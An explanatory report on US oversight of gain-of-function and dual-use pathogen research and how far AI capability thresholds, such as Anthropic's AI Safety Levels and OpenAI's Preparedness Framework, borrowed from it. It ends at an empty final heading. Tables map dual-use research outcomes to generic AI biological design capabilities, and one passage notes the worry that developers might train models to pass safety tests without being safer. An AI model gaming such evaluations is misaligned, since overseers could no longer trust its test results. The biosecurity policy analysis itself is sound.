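# Gain-of-Function and Dual-Use Research Oversight as a Precedent for AI Capability Thresholds

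## US rules for risky pathogen research and what an AI capability threshold is

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Taken literally, the term covers much of ordinary biology, and similar changes happen in nature, for example when influenza viruses replicate. In policy debate, it usually means work that could make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. Virologists who do this work hope to learn which changes to expect in the wild and to prepare vaccines and surveillance for them. Critics worry that a laboratory accident or deliberate misuse of the results could start an outbreak. For *High Risk Research* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the literature and found broad consensus about the risks, but no broad agreement on how far the research had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

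Since 2012 the US government has tried to decide in advance which risky pathogen experiments need special scrutiny. It has rewritten its rules several times, halted funding twice, and in July 2026 barred federal funding for one defined class of work. People who write or debate rules for artificial intelligence face a similar question about the level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. They have cited the pathogen record both as a model and as a warning. To judge either use, readers need to know what the rules required, whom they applied to, and what legal force they had.

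### Containment, possession and research oversight

A US laboratory that works with a dangerous pathogen may be subject to three sets of rules at once, and people tend to confuse them in public debate.

Containment rules cover how people do the work. They use four biosafety levels (BSLs), which are grades of laboratory containment matched to the hazard of the agent and the work. The levels range from BSL-1, a teaching laboratory that follows basic safety practices, to BSL-4, a sealed suite for the deadliest agents. They come from a manual that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, publishes with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The manual is advisory, although GAO describes it as the overarching guidance for biosafety practice in the country. NIH also has its own containment guidelines for work with engineered genetic material.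 In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing those guidelines with a policy for all biohazards. Containment rules don't determine whether an experiment is worth doing, so a study can run at the right biosafety level and still be one that a funder ought to refuse.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which is established by statute, governs who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins, and it applies to everyone, regardless of who funds the work. The National Academies report *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) dates the program to 1996, when Congress responded to an attempt by a researcher with white supremacist ties to obtain plague bacteria from a culture collection. At first the program covered only transfers of 42 pathogens and toxins. After the anthrax mailings of 2001, Congress barred certain categories of people from possessing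 listed agents and added registration and background checks. Registered laboratories must also report any theft, loss or release. The program requires prior review of a few types of experiment, but it mainly regulates custody and places no conditions on what scientists publish.

Research oversight covers whether an experiment should go ahead, in what form, and how much of the result should be made public. The gain-of-function rules fall into this category. They are legally the weakest of the three because the government has imposed them mostly as conditions on its own grants and contracts. A company that takes no federal money could ignore them all without breaking the law, though the select agent statutes and the criminal ban on biological weapons would still apply to it.

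A university group studying Ebola virus on a federal grant in 2016, for example, worked at BSL-4, registered with the Select Agent Program, and put its staff through background checks. It also had to determine whether its planned experiment belonged to a class that needed extra review. If the group changed the experiment but kept the virus, the biosafety level and Select Agent requirements would usually stay the same, but the need for extra review might change.

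### The Fink report and the H5N1 papers

American policy on publishing science long rested on a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985. It left fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and made classification the means of control where national security required it. The directive addressed Soviet acquisition of American technology, and the study that preceded it did not explicitly consider biology.

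In 2004 a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink examined dual-use research in biology, meaning legitimate research whose results someone else could use to cause harm. The Fink report backed a domestic oversight system but warned that it would give little protection unless other countries adopted one too. Following the report's recommendations, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2005, a body of outside experts to advise health officials and the agencies that fund biology. Because almost any microbiology could conceivably be misused, the board defined a small category in 2007 called dual-use research of concern (DURC), which covers legitimate life-science research that can reasonably be anticipated to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to do serious harm.

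This remained advice for several years. In 2011, two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 avian influenza viruses that they had made more transmissible. H5N1 had passed directly from birds to people in Hong Kong in 1997, killing some of them, but there was no evidence that it spread between people. The two papers described how a virus might acquire that ability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the dispute over these papers brought the phrase "gain of function" into policy debate.

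The NSABB reviewed both papers in December 2011 and unanimously recommended publishing them only if the authors removed parts of the methods. It also wanted researchers with a legitimate need to be able to see the removed parts. The recommendation caused an uproar, and nobody had the power to enforce it. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, told the board on legal advice that it had no authority to redact manuscripts, and the government could not compel the authors to withhold unclassified work. Even voluntary redaction could be complicated, because once an agency decides that part of a study should not leave the country, export-control law can require a licence before anyone shows that part to a foreign scientist, including one who works in the United States.

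In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the two papers and voted for publication, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other. The decision partly reflected a change of mind about the danger, since the board had received new information about the research. The National Academies also cite the government's inability to enforce redaction as a reason. The six dissenting votes suggest that the revisions had not satisfied everyone.

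The government announced its first DURC policy on 29 March 2012, the first day of the two-day meeting at which the board voted. A new charter the following month ended the board's role in reviewing specific experiments. Officials seem to have concluded that the manuscript stage was a bad time to intervene. From then on the rules focused on grants, where the government did have leverage.

### From review to prohibition, 2012–2026

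Six documents make up the sequence. The agents and experiments appear here only in the general categories that the policies themselves use.

| Document | What triggered review | Who reviewed | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DURC policy, 2012 | One of 15 listed agents together with one of seven experiment types | The federal agency funding the work | A risk plan, limits on communication, refusal or loss of funding |
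| Institutional DURC policy, 2014 | The same combination | A committee at the researcher's institution | A risk plan that the institution monitors and reports to the funder |
| P3CO framework, 2017 | A proposal expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | The health department, before funding | Funding, funding with conditions, or refusal |
| Merged policy, 2024 | Research in either of two categories, one for DURC and one for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The institution, then the funding agency, with higher review for the pandemic category | A risk plan that needs federal approval before work starts |
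| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | Any of seven outcomes, plus possible significant societal consequences | Funding agencies, under White House guidance | Suspension or termination of funding |
| Policy of July 2026 | Much the same seven outcomes and a similar test of harm | The researcher, the institution, the funding agency and a new independent body | A funding ban, or funding only after review for work near the line |

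The 2012 policy applied only to projects that matched an entry on each of two lists. The first named 15 agents and toxins, including highly pathogenic avian influenza, the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The second named seven kinds of experiment: those that make an agent more harmful, weaken immunity or vaccines against it, help it resist treatment or escape detection, increase its stability or spread, change which hosts it can infect, make a host population more susceptible, or recreate an extinct agent. A researcher could usually tell in a minute that a project fell outside the policy. But the policy also left gaps. For example, the first list omitted the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

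A match meant that someone had to assess whether the project met the definition of DURC and, if it did, agree a plan with the funding agency to reduce the risk. The plan could restrict where and how the results appeared, or ask the authors to redact them voluntarily. In extreme cases the agency could refuse or withdraw funding, or make classification a condition of the grant. In June 2017 a White House official told the National Academies that no agency had reported any voluntary redactions under the policy.

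The 2012 policy placed responsibility mainly on federal agencies. A second policy, released in September 2014, gave some of it to universities and other institutions. Each institution that had federal life-science funding and conducted research within the policy's scope needed an Institutional Review Entity, a committee that judged whether a project was DURC, drafted the risk plan and checked that the researchers followed it. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the preparedness office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), justifies this role on the grounds that institutions know best what goes on in their own laboratories. Institutions could extend the same review to other research, but federal oversight did not extend beyond the two lists.

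About three weeks later, in October 2014, the White House halted new funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, a pause that lasted until December 2017. Several federal laboratories had reported serious safety lapses in the summer of 2014. By then, the National Academies observe, the main worry about this research had moved from biosecurity (theft and misuse) to biosafety (accidents). The DURC rules fitted the newer worry poorly because they defined the research they covered by whether others might "misapply" the knowledge it produced, rather than by the risk of a virus escaping from a lab.

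The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published guidance on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) for all departments in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its own P3CO framework that December. P3CO review depended on a forecast of what the research would produce rather than on a match between lists. Reviewers asked whether a proposal was reasonably likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, which is roughly a pathogen that can spread widely and uncontrollably in humans and cause severe disease, and whose transmissibility or virulence someone has increased. If so, the funding agency referred the proposal to the department, where reviewers weighed its risks and benefits and the laboratory's capacity to do the work safely before it could be funded. HHS had already been running special reviews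 since February 2013 for proposals that might make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals.

The P3CO guidance addressed every department that might fund such work, but it was only a recommendation. According to the Congressional Research Service, HHS was the only department that ever developed a review process under it.

From 2017, an investigator might face two sets of rules with different triggers and different reviewers. OSTP merged them in a May 2024 policy that was to take effect a year later. Category 1 covered dual-use research of concern, and Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which replaced the P3CO class. Researchers were to check their work against both categories when they proposed it and for as long as it ran. If it fell within either, the institution's committee would help write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan. Under NIH's implementation notice,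 work could not begin or continue until the agency had approved the plan. COGR, an association of research universities, told its members to expect a substantial increase in the number of protocols their committees would have to review.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which ordered OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. It also required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime, and to end support for it in countries of concern such as China and in other countries without adequate oversight. On 7 May NIH stopped taking new applications for this research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research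 and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June, NIH (2025) moved to terminate or suspend existing projects.

The 120-day deadline passed at the start of September 2025, and the replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In July 2025, while the replacement was still pending, the Congressional Research Service wrote that it was unclear whether research due to come under the 2024 policy still fell under the older policies it was supposed to retire.

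The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and the oversight in the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. Its central category is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which federal agencies may not fund. A project falls into this category if it aims at, reaches, or runs a substantial risk of reaching any of seven outcomes, and could also lead to "significant negative societal consequences".

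The new policy's seven outcomes are the 2012 policy's seven experiment types with small changes of wording, but the list of 15 agents is gone. The policy applies to any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can harm people, animals, plants or even equipment, and it relies on the test of societal harm, instead of the agent list, to narrow its scope. The government describes this as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach, which is accurate for the agents but less so for the experiments, which are still listed. The larger change is that a match now leads to a refusal if the harm test is met, whereas in 2012 it led to an assessment and a plan.

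A second class, "potential" DGOF research, still goes through review. It covers work that could produce one of the seven outcomes and significant harm. The researcher must declare such work, and the institution's committee and then an independent federal body must review it before an agency decides. Breaches can lead to loss of funding. Under the P3CO framework, reviewers could conclude that a dangerous experiment was worth its risks and let it proceed. The new federal body is instead meant to keep projects out of the prohibited class, and the policy specifies that a risk plan "is not a plan on how to allow for the performance of DGOF".

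The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. The rules do apply once someone proposes to make such an agent. The policy also does not cover privately funded research at institutions without federal life-science money, and stopping that research would take new legislation, according to the policy's text. Research abroad has separate rules, with a flat ban for countries and institutions of concern and a risk assessment for places with weak oversight. Microbiologists immediately objected to the policy's breadth. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota.

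By mid-November 2026 the new system was still not fully running. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, or until 17 November, but its opening pages allow 180 days, or until January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers with entries up to 16 November, still listed that guidance among matters to watch. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every project that the agency had flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until its own requirements are ready, so the suspension that began in 2025 continued for those projects even after the policy meant to end it was issued.

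### Thresholds for AI systems

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which a developer must either stop or add the safeguards its policy requires for that level. One example might be the ability to give a non-expert real help in acquiring a biological weapon. Developers test for such abilities with dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with such thresholds, dealing mainly with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomous action.

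How much damage a capable model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, whether they can get access, and how well prepared everyone else is. A risk threshold instead limits the probability and severity of the harm itself. Other industries have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites US aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

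Risk thresholds and capability thresholds can work together. A company or regulator first decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards. Koessler and colleagues prefer this to deciding on risk estimates alone, because nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably and abilities are easier to test. They also found that companies setting capability thresholds had mostly considered whether an ability could lead to catastrophe rather than how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

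The European Union's AI Act already sets a cruder threshold in law, based on training compute rather than capability. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. Training compute is easy to count and can be forecast before a model exists, but it is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to select models for closer study.

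Two more terms describe what a developer or government does with a threshold. An if-then commitment is a promise to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability. The capability is expected to arrive, and development may continue only if the safeguards are ready. A red line is a capability or behaviour that an AI system should never be allowed to have or show, whatever safeguards are in place.

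The DURC policies and the P3CO framework were conditional. If a proposal fitted the description, it required review and precautions, but the work might still go ahead. The 2026 ban is closer to a red line, at least for federally funded research. Its definition of dangerous research combines two kinds of threshold. The seven outcomes resemble capability thresholds, since they describe what an altered organism could do, while the clause about societal consequences is a risk threshold expressed in words, with no figure for probability or harm. Regulators elsewhere have generally put numbers on such limits, and Koessler and colleagues found purely qualitative risk thresholds to be very uncommon.

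## How far AI thresholds were drawn from the pathogen rules

The founding documents show little sign that AI companies took their thresholds from the gain-of-function rules, although both try to settle in advance what counts as too dangerous. Three texts from 2023 set out what an AI capability threshold is and what should happen when a model reaches one. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) described how developers could test for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed ways for governments to regulate the most capable models. Anthropic (2023) then published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied specific safeguards to specific levels of ability. None of these texts mentions dual-use research of concern or the P3CO framework, and gain-of-function research comes up only once, in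 a passing comparison in Shevlane et al.

A missing citation is weak evidence about what the authors had read, and some of them clearly knew the virology debate. The pathogen rules the authors drew on were those for containment and possession. They made almost no use of the rules for deciding whether an experiment should go ahead, which are the subject of the "gain of function" debate.

### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

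The clearest borrowing is in Anthropic's policy, which sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that the company describes as "modeled loosely after" the US biosafety levels. ASL-1 is for systems that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a 2018 language model or a chess program. ASL-2 covered the company's models at the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. ASL-3 is for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before first training an ASL-3 model.

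Each ASL, like each biosafety level, adds precautions to those of the level below. Strictly speaking, both kinds of level refer to the precautions, not to the model or pathogen being contained. Anthropic makes this point about ASLs in a footnote, but adds that it is convenient to speak of "an ASL-3 model", much as people speak of a BSL-4 virus.

Under a containment scale, work is presumed to go ahead once the laboratory has assessed how hazardous the agent is and put the matching precautions in place. Anthropic carried this presumption over to its models, writing that its goal was "not to prohibit development" but to make their use safe. Under its promise to pause, training therefore stops if the safeguards fall behind and resumes once they catch up.

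If a model passes the ASL-3 tests partway through training and the ASL-3 containment measures are ready, Anthropic activates them and continues. If the measures aren't ready, it pauses and checks whether the tests were too cautious. If they were, it writes better tests, updates its policy and continues. If the model is close to the dangerous level, Anthropic resumes training only after it has defined the next level and put its containment measures in place. If the model has already exceeded the dangerous level, the company locks down access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and its executives consider deleting them.

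This procedure never requires anyone to decide whether the model is worth its risks. That was a central question under the P3CO framework, where reviewers from outside the laboratory proposing the work weighed its expected benefits against its risks and could refuse to fund it. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic set the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results itself. Its board had to approve changes to the policy, and a designated employee reported to the board every quarter. The company suggested external audits for ASL-4, but only as part of an early guess about what that level might need.

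These gaps are to be expected in a framework modeled on biosafety levels, since other rules govern whether the work is done at all. An AI company that copied only the containment scale would have to find an equivalent to those rules elsewhere or do without one.

Anthropic acknowledged that the analogy was imperfect. The highest biosafety levels are for pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs are for systems that nobody has built. The company therefore expected to start acting on parts of its policy before it could specify the rest. It also thought there would probably be levels beyond ASL-4, while the biosafety scale ends at four.

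Another difference is that a laboratory usually knows a good deal about a pathogen before it chooses a biosafety level, while a developer often doesn't know what a new model can do until someone tests it. Anthropic therefore had to add a testing schedule, which has no real counterpart in a containment scale. It promised to test for the next level's capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. It also aimed to have the tests trigger early, with a sixfold margin in effective compute before a model reached the level of ability that worried the company. That margin was larger than the gap between tests so that training could continue safely while staff evaluated the model.

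Anthropic also promised to forecast a model's capabilities before each training run, which brings the policy closer to P3CO review, though the company doesn't mention the similarity. But the forecasts were meant only to inform executives and the board. Binding decisions had to wait for test results, whereas P3CO decisions were based on the forecast itself.

An ASL also covers more than a biosafety level does. Anthropic's "containment" measures address the risks of merely possessing a powerful model, including theft. At ASL-3, the company promised enough security that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. For pathogens, protection against theft falls mainly under the Federal Select Agent Program. Anthropic's scale therefore combines safety and security requirements that American biosafety law and guidance keep separate.

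The "deployment" measures have no equivalent, because a virology laboratory doesn't offer its viruses to the public. Anthropic promised to release an ASL-3 model only if experts had tried hard to extract dangerous help from it and failed. It would also monitor how people used the model, and in limited cases it might give vetted researchers access to capabilities that it kept from everyone else, such as biology skills useful in cancer research. This selective access resembles the NSABB's plan for the parts it wanted removed from the H5N1 papers, but nothing in the policy connects the two. Selective access is a fairly obvious way to handle information that is useful to some people and dangerous in the hands of others.

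Anthropic said the policy's commitments drew on a framework that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models, were then developing, and on emerging government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. By its account, the biosafety manual was not the main source. Biosafety contributed the idea of numbered levels with cumulative precautions, and a name that would make the idea easy to grasp.

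Anthropic has since moved away from even that part. In October 2024 it restricted the term "ASL" to safeguards, which if anything brought the term closer to its biosafety model. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level before reaching the one below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, keeps ASLs as a label for present safeguards, calls fixed lists of controls for future capabilities "overly rigid", and no longer mentions biosafety levels.

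### The select agent rules as a model for licensing

Anderljung and colleagues drew on a different part of the pathogen system when they considered how to make developers comply with safety standards. One option was to require a government licence. Most of their precedents came from air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where a company generally needs permission before it does something dangerous, and must then report to the government and follow safety rules.

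A licence to release a model might not be enough, however. Someone could steal the model before its release. It could also affect the world before formal deployment if the developer used it internally or let outside workers test it. The authors therefore considered licensing development as well. They admitted that this is less common, but gave two examples from other fields: the special certificate that the United States requires for experimental aircraft, and the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories to register, follow handling rules and accept inspections.

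This was a sensible choice for the paper's purpose, because the program binds everyone, while the DURC and P3CO rules worked through federal funding and so gave the government no leverage over companies that didn't seek grants. The paper doesn't give this reason, but a regulator that wanted to reach private AI companies would have found little to use in the gain-of-function policies of 2023.

Select agent law also appears in the paper's appendix, in a discussion of how to define capabilities that are "sufficiently dangerous" to regulate. One approach would let an expert regulator keep a list and revise it as circumstances changed. The authors worried that regulators would expand such a list over time and burden harmless work. Congress could guard against this by specifying the factors a regulator must consider before adding a capability, which they noted is common in American administrative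 law. In a footnote, they cited the example of 42 U.S.C. § 262a, the statute behind the select agent list. They suggested the scale and probability of the harm a capability would add as a possible factor for AI, but conceded that such estimates would be "exceedingly difficult and contentious".

That uses pathogen law in more detail than the biosafety comparison does, since it concerns how a legal definition might work. But it is a proposal, and the paper recommended licensing only for the riskiest AI activities, if other approaches seemed inadequate. The paper also said it had no definition precise enough for binding rules.

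The paper sought a definition that would let a developer tell whether a planned model falls under the rules before building it, a requirement familiar from the P3CO framework. It therefore considered training compute, which a company can calculate in advance, as a rough substitute for capability. P3CO reviewers had worked without such a number since 2017. Their six years of experience with that problem might have been useful, and it is a little surprising that the paper omits it while discussing the Select Agent Program in some detail.

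### Comparisons with pathogens and virology

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), three months after Anthropic published its own. It also uses graded levels, but they run from "low" through "medium" and "high" to "critical". Each of four kinds of risk gets its own grade: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

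OpenAI's framework credits other organizations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies. In an October 2024 note that remains in the company's version history, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had aimed to give others an example to draw on. So if biosafety levels influenced OpenAI's grades, they probably did so through an AI company's policy rather than directly. Graded risk scales are also common enough that OpenAI could have arrived at one independently.

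OpenAI's grades refer explicitly to pathogens once. A model reaches the critical level for weapons if, among other possibilities, it enables an expert to develop a new threat comparable to a "CDC Class A biological agent". OpenAI explains the comparison by noting that such agents have high mortality and spread easily, and it estimates that a new one could cause millions of deaths. The company took a measure of severity from public health, but not the procedures for reviewing pathogen research.

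*Model evaluation for extreme risks* also discusses gain-of-function research only briefly. Shevlane and colleagues mainly proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and for any tendency to use them harmfully. They then listed ways in which such testing could itself do harm. For instance, researchers might deliberately train a model to be dangerous in order to study it. The authors were less concerned if the researchers only applied standard methods to an existing model. If producing the dangerous ability took original research, the authors thought the work was arguably comparable to gain-of-function research in virology, especially when the resulting model was highly capable and general. Such a project might need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

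This is the closest any of the three founding texts comes to the subject of the DURC and P3CO policies, because it concerns whether and how an experiment should proceed. The comparison applies to a narrow class of safety research, and Shevlane and colleagues did not extend it to ordinary training, where developers may produce a dangerous capability without looking for it. They also did not describe the policies that govern gain-of-function research or propose copying them. Others have since compared AI testing more broadly with gain-of-function work.

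The same paper draws several analogies besides this one. It cites food, drugs, airliners and cars for the general idea of testing a product's safety, and the Volkswagen emissions scandal for the concern that developers might train models to pass a test without making them safer.

Shevlane and colleagues warned that publishing results that show a new offensive technology could spur others to invest in it, and that publishing evaluation datasets and methods could help people build dangerous models. These concerns are close to the dispute over the H5N1 papers, the most famous episode in the gain-of-function record. Yet the precedent they chose was the atomic bomb, whose most valuable secret in the 1940s was reportedly that it could be built at all. If the gain-of-function record had been their main guide, they would hardly have left out the H5N1 dispute here.

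### "Dual-use" in AI policy

"Dual-use" is the most widespread term the two fields share, but also the weakest evidence that AI thresholds borrowed from the pathogen rules. Anthropic's 2023 policy calls AI systems "dual-use technologies" that people could use to cause large-scale harm. Anderljung and colleagues apply the word to capabilities such as persuasive writing, which is central to what language models do but also useful for targeted misinformation. Shevlane and colleagues apply it to datasets for testing dangerous capabilities, since another developer could train a model on them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes, without using the word, biological and chemical capabilities that can lead to cures but can also make weapons easier to build.

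AI texts could have adopted the term "dual-use" without drawing on the DURC policies, because it was already standard in export control for goods with both civilian and military uses. In the life sciences, the NSABB made an important change by adding "of concern", which narrowed the term to a small class of research. AI texts generally use the broad term without that restriction. Every capable model is dual-use, so the label gives a regulator very little information.

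President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 restricted the term "dual-use foundation model" to, roughly, broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. Models that could easily be modified to perform that well also counted. One of the order's examples was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to acquire biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology then used the term in draft guidance on misuse. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

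Like "of concern" in biology, the definition of a dual-use foundation model picks out a dangerous minority from a field where nearly everything has some harmful use. Its wording doesn't settle whether the drafters had the biological policies in mind. The definition covers a product, identified by its size and by what it can do or could easily be made to do, whereas DURC is a category of research, which an institution can assess while the work is still a proposal.

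On this evidence, the founding texts copied none of the gain-of-function rules. Anthropic borrowed the structure of a containment scale, and Anderljung and colleagues recommended looking at the law on possession. The other links are shared vocabulary and occasional comparisons. Later lists of capabilities for specialised biological AI models drew more directly on the pathogen rules, starting from the experiments in the DURC policies.

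### AI in the July 2026 pathogen policy

By 2026, AI was also influencing the pathogen rules, since the people writing them had to decide what to do about it. The July 2026 policy sets up a group to monitor AI and exempts most purely computational biology from its funding ban.

The exemption keeps a large amount of harmless modelling out of the review system. It also means the ban doesn't restrict an AI model for being able to produce a dangerous design, even if the same design would be ineligible for funding as a laboratory project.

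## The case for using the pathogen rules as a model

Supporters of the pathogen precedent want developers to test whether AI models can produce dangerous biological designs, an ability the July 2026 policy does not cover. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), a group based largely at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, make the fullest version of this argument in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. Someone could misuse almost any biological knowledge, so evaluators could never test a model for every possible misuse. Biologists had the same problem with experiments. Between the Fink report of 2004 and the merged policy of 2024, they and government officials narrowed a vast field to a few outcomes worth controlling. The paper argues that AI evaluators should start from that work and learn from its shortcomings.

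AI developers had no shared list of their own. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, surveyed what 12 AI developers had made public. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published thresholds for biological risk. One of Anthropic's depended on whether people using its model answered bioweapons questions at least 25% more accurately than people using Google alone. Pannu and colleagues thought "bioweapons planning" was too vague to measure, and hard to measure at all in a model that doesn't work in ordinary language. They wanted evaluators to ask whether a model makes a catastrophe more likely, whatever its user intends.

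### From experiments to AI capabilities

Pannu and colleagues focus mainly on biological AI models, which work with large amounts of biological data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. For each outcome that US policy singles out for risk assessment, they asked what a model would have to do to produce it or to make the laboratory work much faster. The 2024 version of their analysis used the seven experiment types in the original policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC). The 2025 version uses the merged policy, which has nine outcomes in Category 1 (DURC) and four in Category 2 (pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential).

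| Category in the 2024 policy | Outcome of the research | Matching AI capability, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A pathogen spreads more easily in humans | Designing this trait, or modelling evolution towards it |
| 2 | A pathogen causes worse disease in humans | Designing this trait, or modelling evolution towards it |
| 2 | A pathogen evades human immunity | Designing variants that existing immunity would not stop |
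| 2 | Someone makes, uses or transfers a pandemic pathogen | Guiding or carrying out the laboratory work, or helping someone acquire the pathogen |
| 1 | A pathogen spreads more easily within or between species | Designing transmissibility |
| 1 | A pathogen becomes more virulent, or a harmless microbe becomes virulent | Designing virulence |
| 1 | A toxin becomes more toxic, or a new toxin results | Designing toxic molecules or proteins |
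| 1 | An agent becomes more stable or easier to disseminate | Modelling and designing its behaviour in the environment |
| 1 | An agent affects new hosts or tissues | Designing changes in host range |
| 1 | An agent becomes harder to detect | Designing sequences that diagnostics or checks on DNA orders would miss |
| 1 | An agent resists drugs or other countermeasures | Designing resistance |
| 1 | An agent defeats existing immunity in people or animals | Designing immune escape |
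| 1 | A host population becomes more susceptible | Designing agents to which particular populations are susceptible |

The right-hand column mostly restates the middle one, with an AI model doing the design work. This helps if the aim is to build on existing consensus, because anyone who accepted the policy's list has little reason to reject the AI version. But like the policy, the AI version has no numerical thresholds, so it doesn't specify how good a model must be at designing transmissibility to warrant concern. Pannu and colleagues call the entries "generic" and illustrative, and leave the thresholds to whoever writes the tests.

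They deliberately left out the names of pathogens. Biotechnologists increasingly move parts of one organism into another, so a dangerous design may not belong to any listed species, and a list can make people feel safer than they are. They accept that lists are clear and easy to follow, and would keep using them to control access to whole organisms. For AI, they think anticipating hazards that nobody has seen before is more important.

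The paper would test for Category 2 capabilities first. A toxin may kill many people, but it harms only those it reaches, whereas a transmissible pathogen can go on spreading long after the original mistake or attack. The four Category 2 outcomes are transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion, and help with making or acquiring a pandemic pathogen. The first three are Category 1 outcomes with humans as the host. The paper would also give priority to comparable outbreaks in animals and plants. It acknowledges that this approach reverses ordinary biosafety practice, which pays more attention to small and common accidents. At the time of writing, it counted only one capability on its whole list as fully realised and scientifically validated, the generation of viral variants that evade immunity.

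### What developers would test

Evaluators can test a language model with a bank of questions, but they need computational tasks to test a model that works with genomes. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, reused ProteinGym, a performance benchmark, as a safety test. Pannu and colleagues want such tests to be standardised, independent of any particular pathogen, and scored with as little human judgement as possible.

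Computational scores are limited evidence because someone usually has to build a design to find out whether it works. Building a dangerous design could cause the accident the test is meant to prevent. Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, analysed 20 interviews from mid-2024, 19 of them with academic virologists. Of the interviewees asked how they would know that a model could design a novel pathogen, most wanted laboratory data and none thought computational results would be enough. Many also doubted that AI would be better than nature at making pathogens more dangerous. The interviews are now old for this field, and researchers have since used genome models to generate new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

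One way around the problem is to test a harmless stand-in. In *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues suggested checking whether AI-controlled robots could make a benign pathogen without human help. The threshold might then be the percentage of steps that AI fully automated.

Each threshold would trigger a response, as in AI companies' own policies. Developers might leave certain data out of training, try to remove dangerous knowledge afterwards, or restrict who can use the model. Pannu and colleagues also mention a government assessment of risks and benefits, similar to what P3CO reviewers did for experiments.

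### The argument for binding rules

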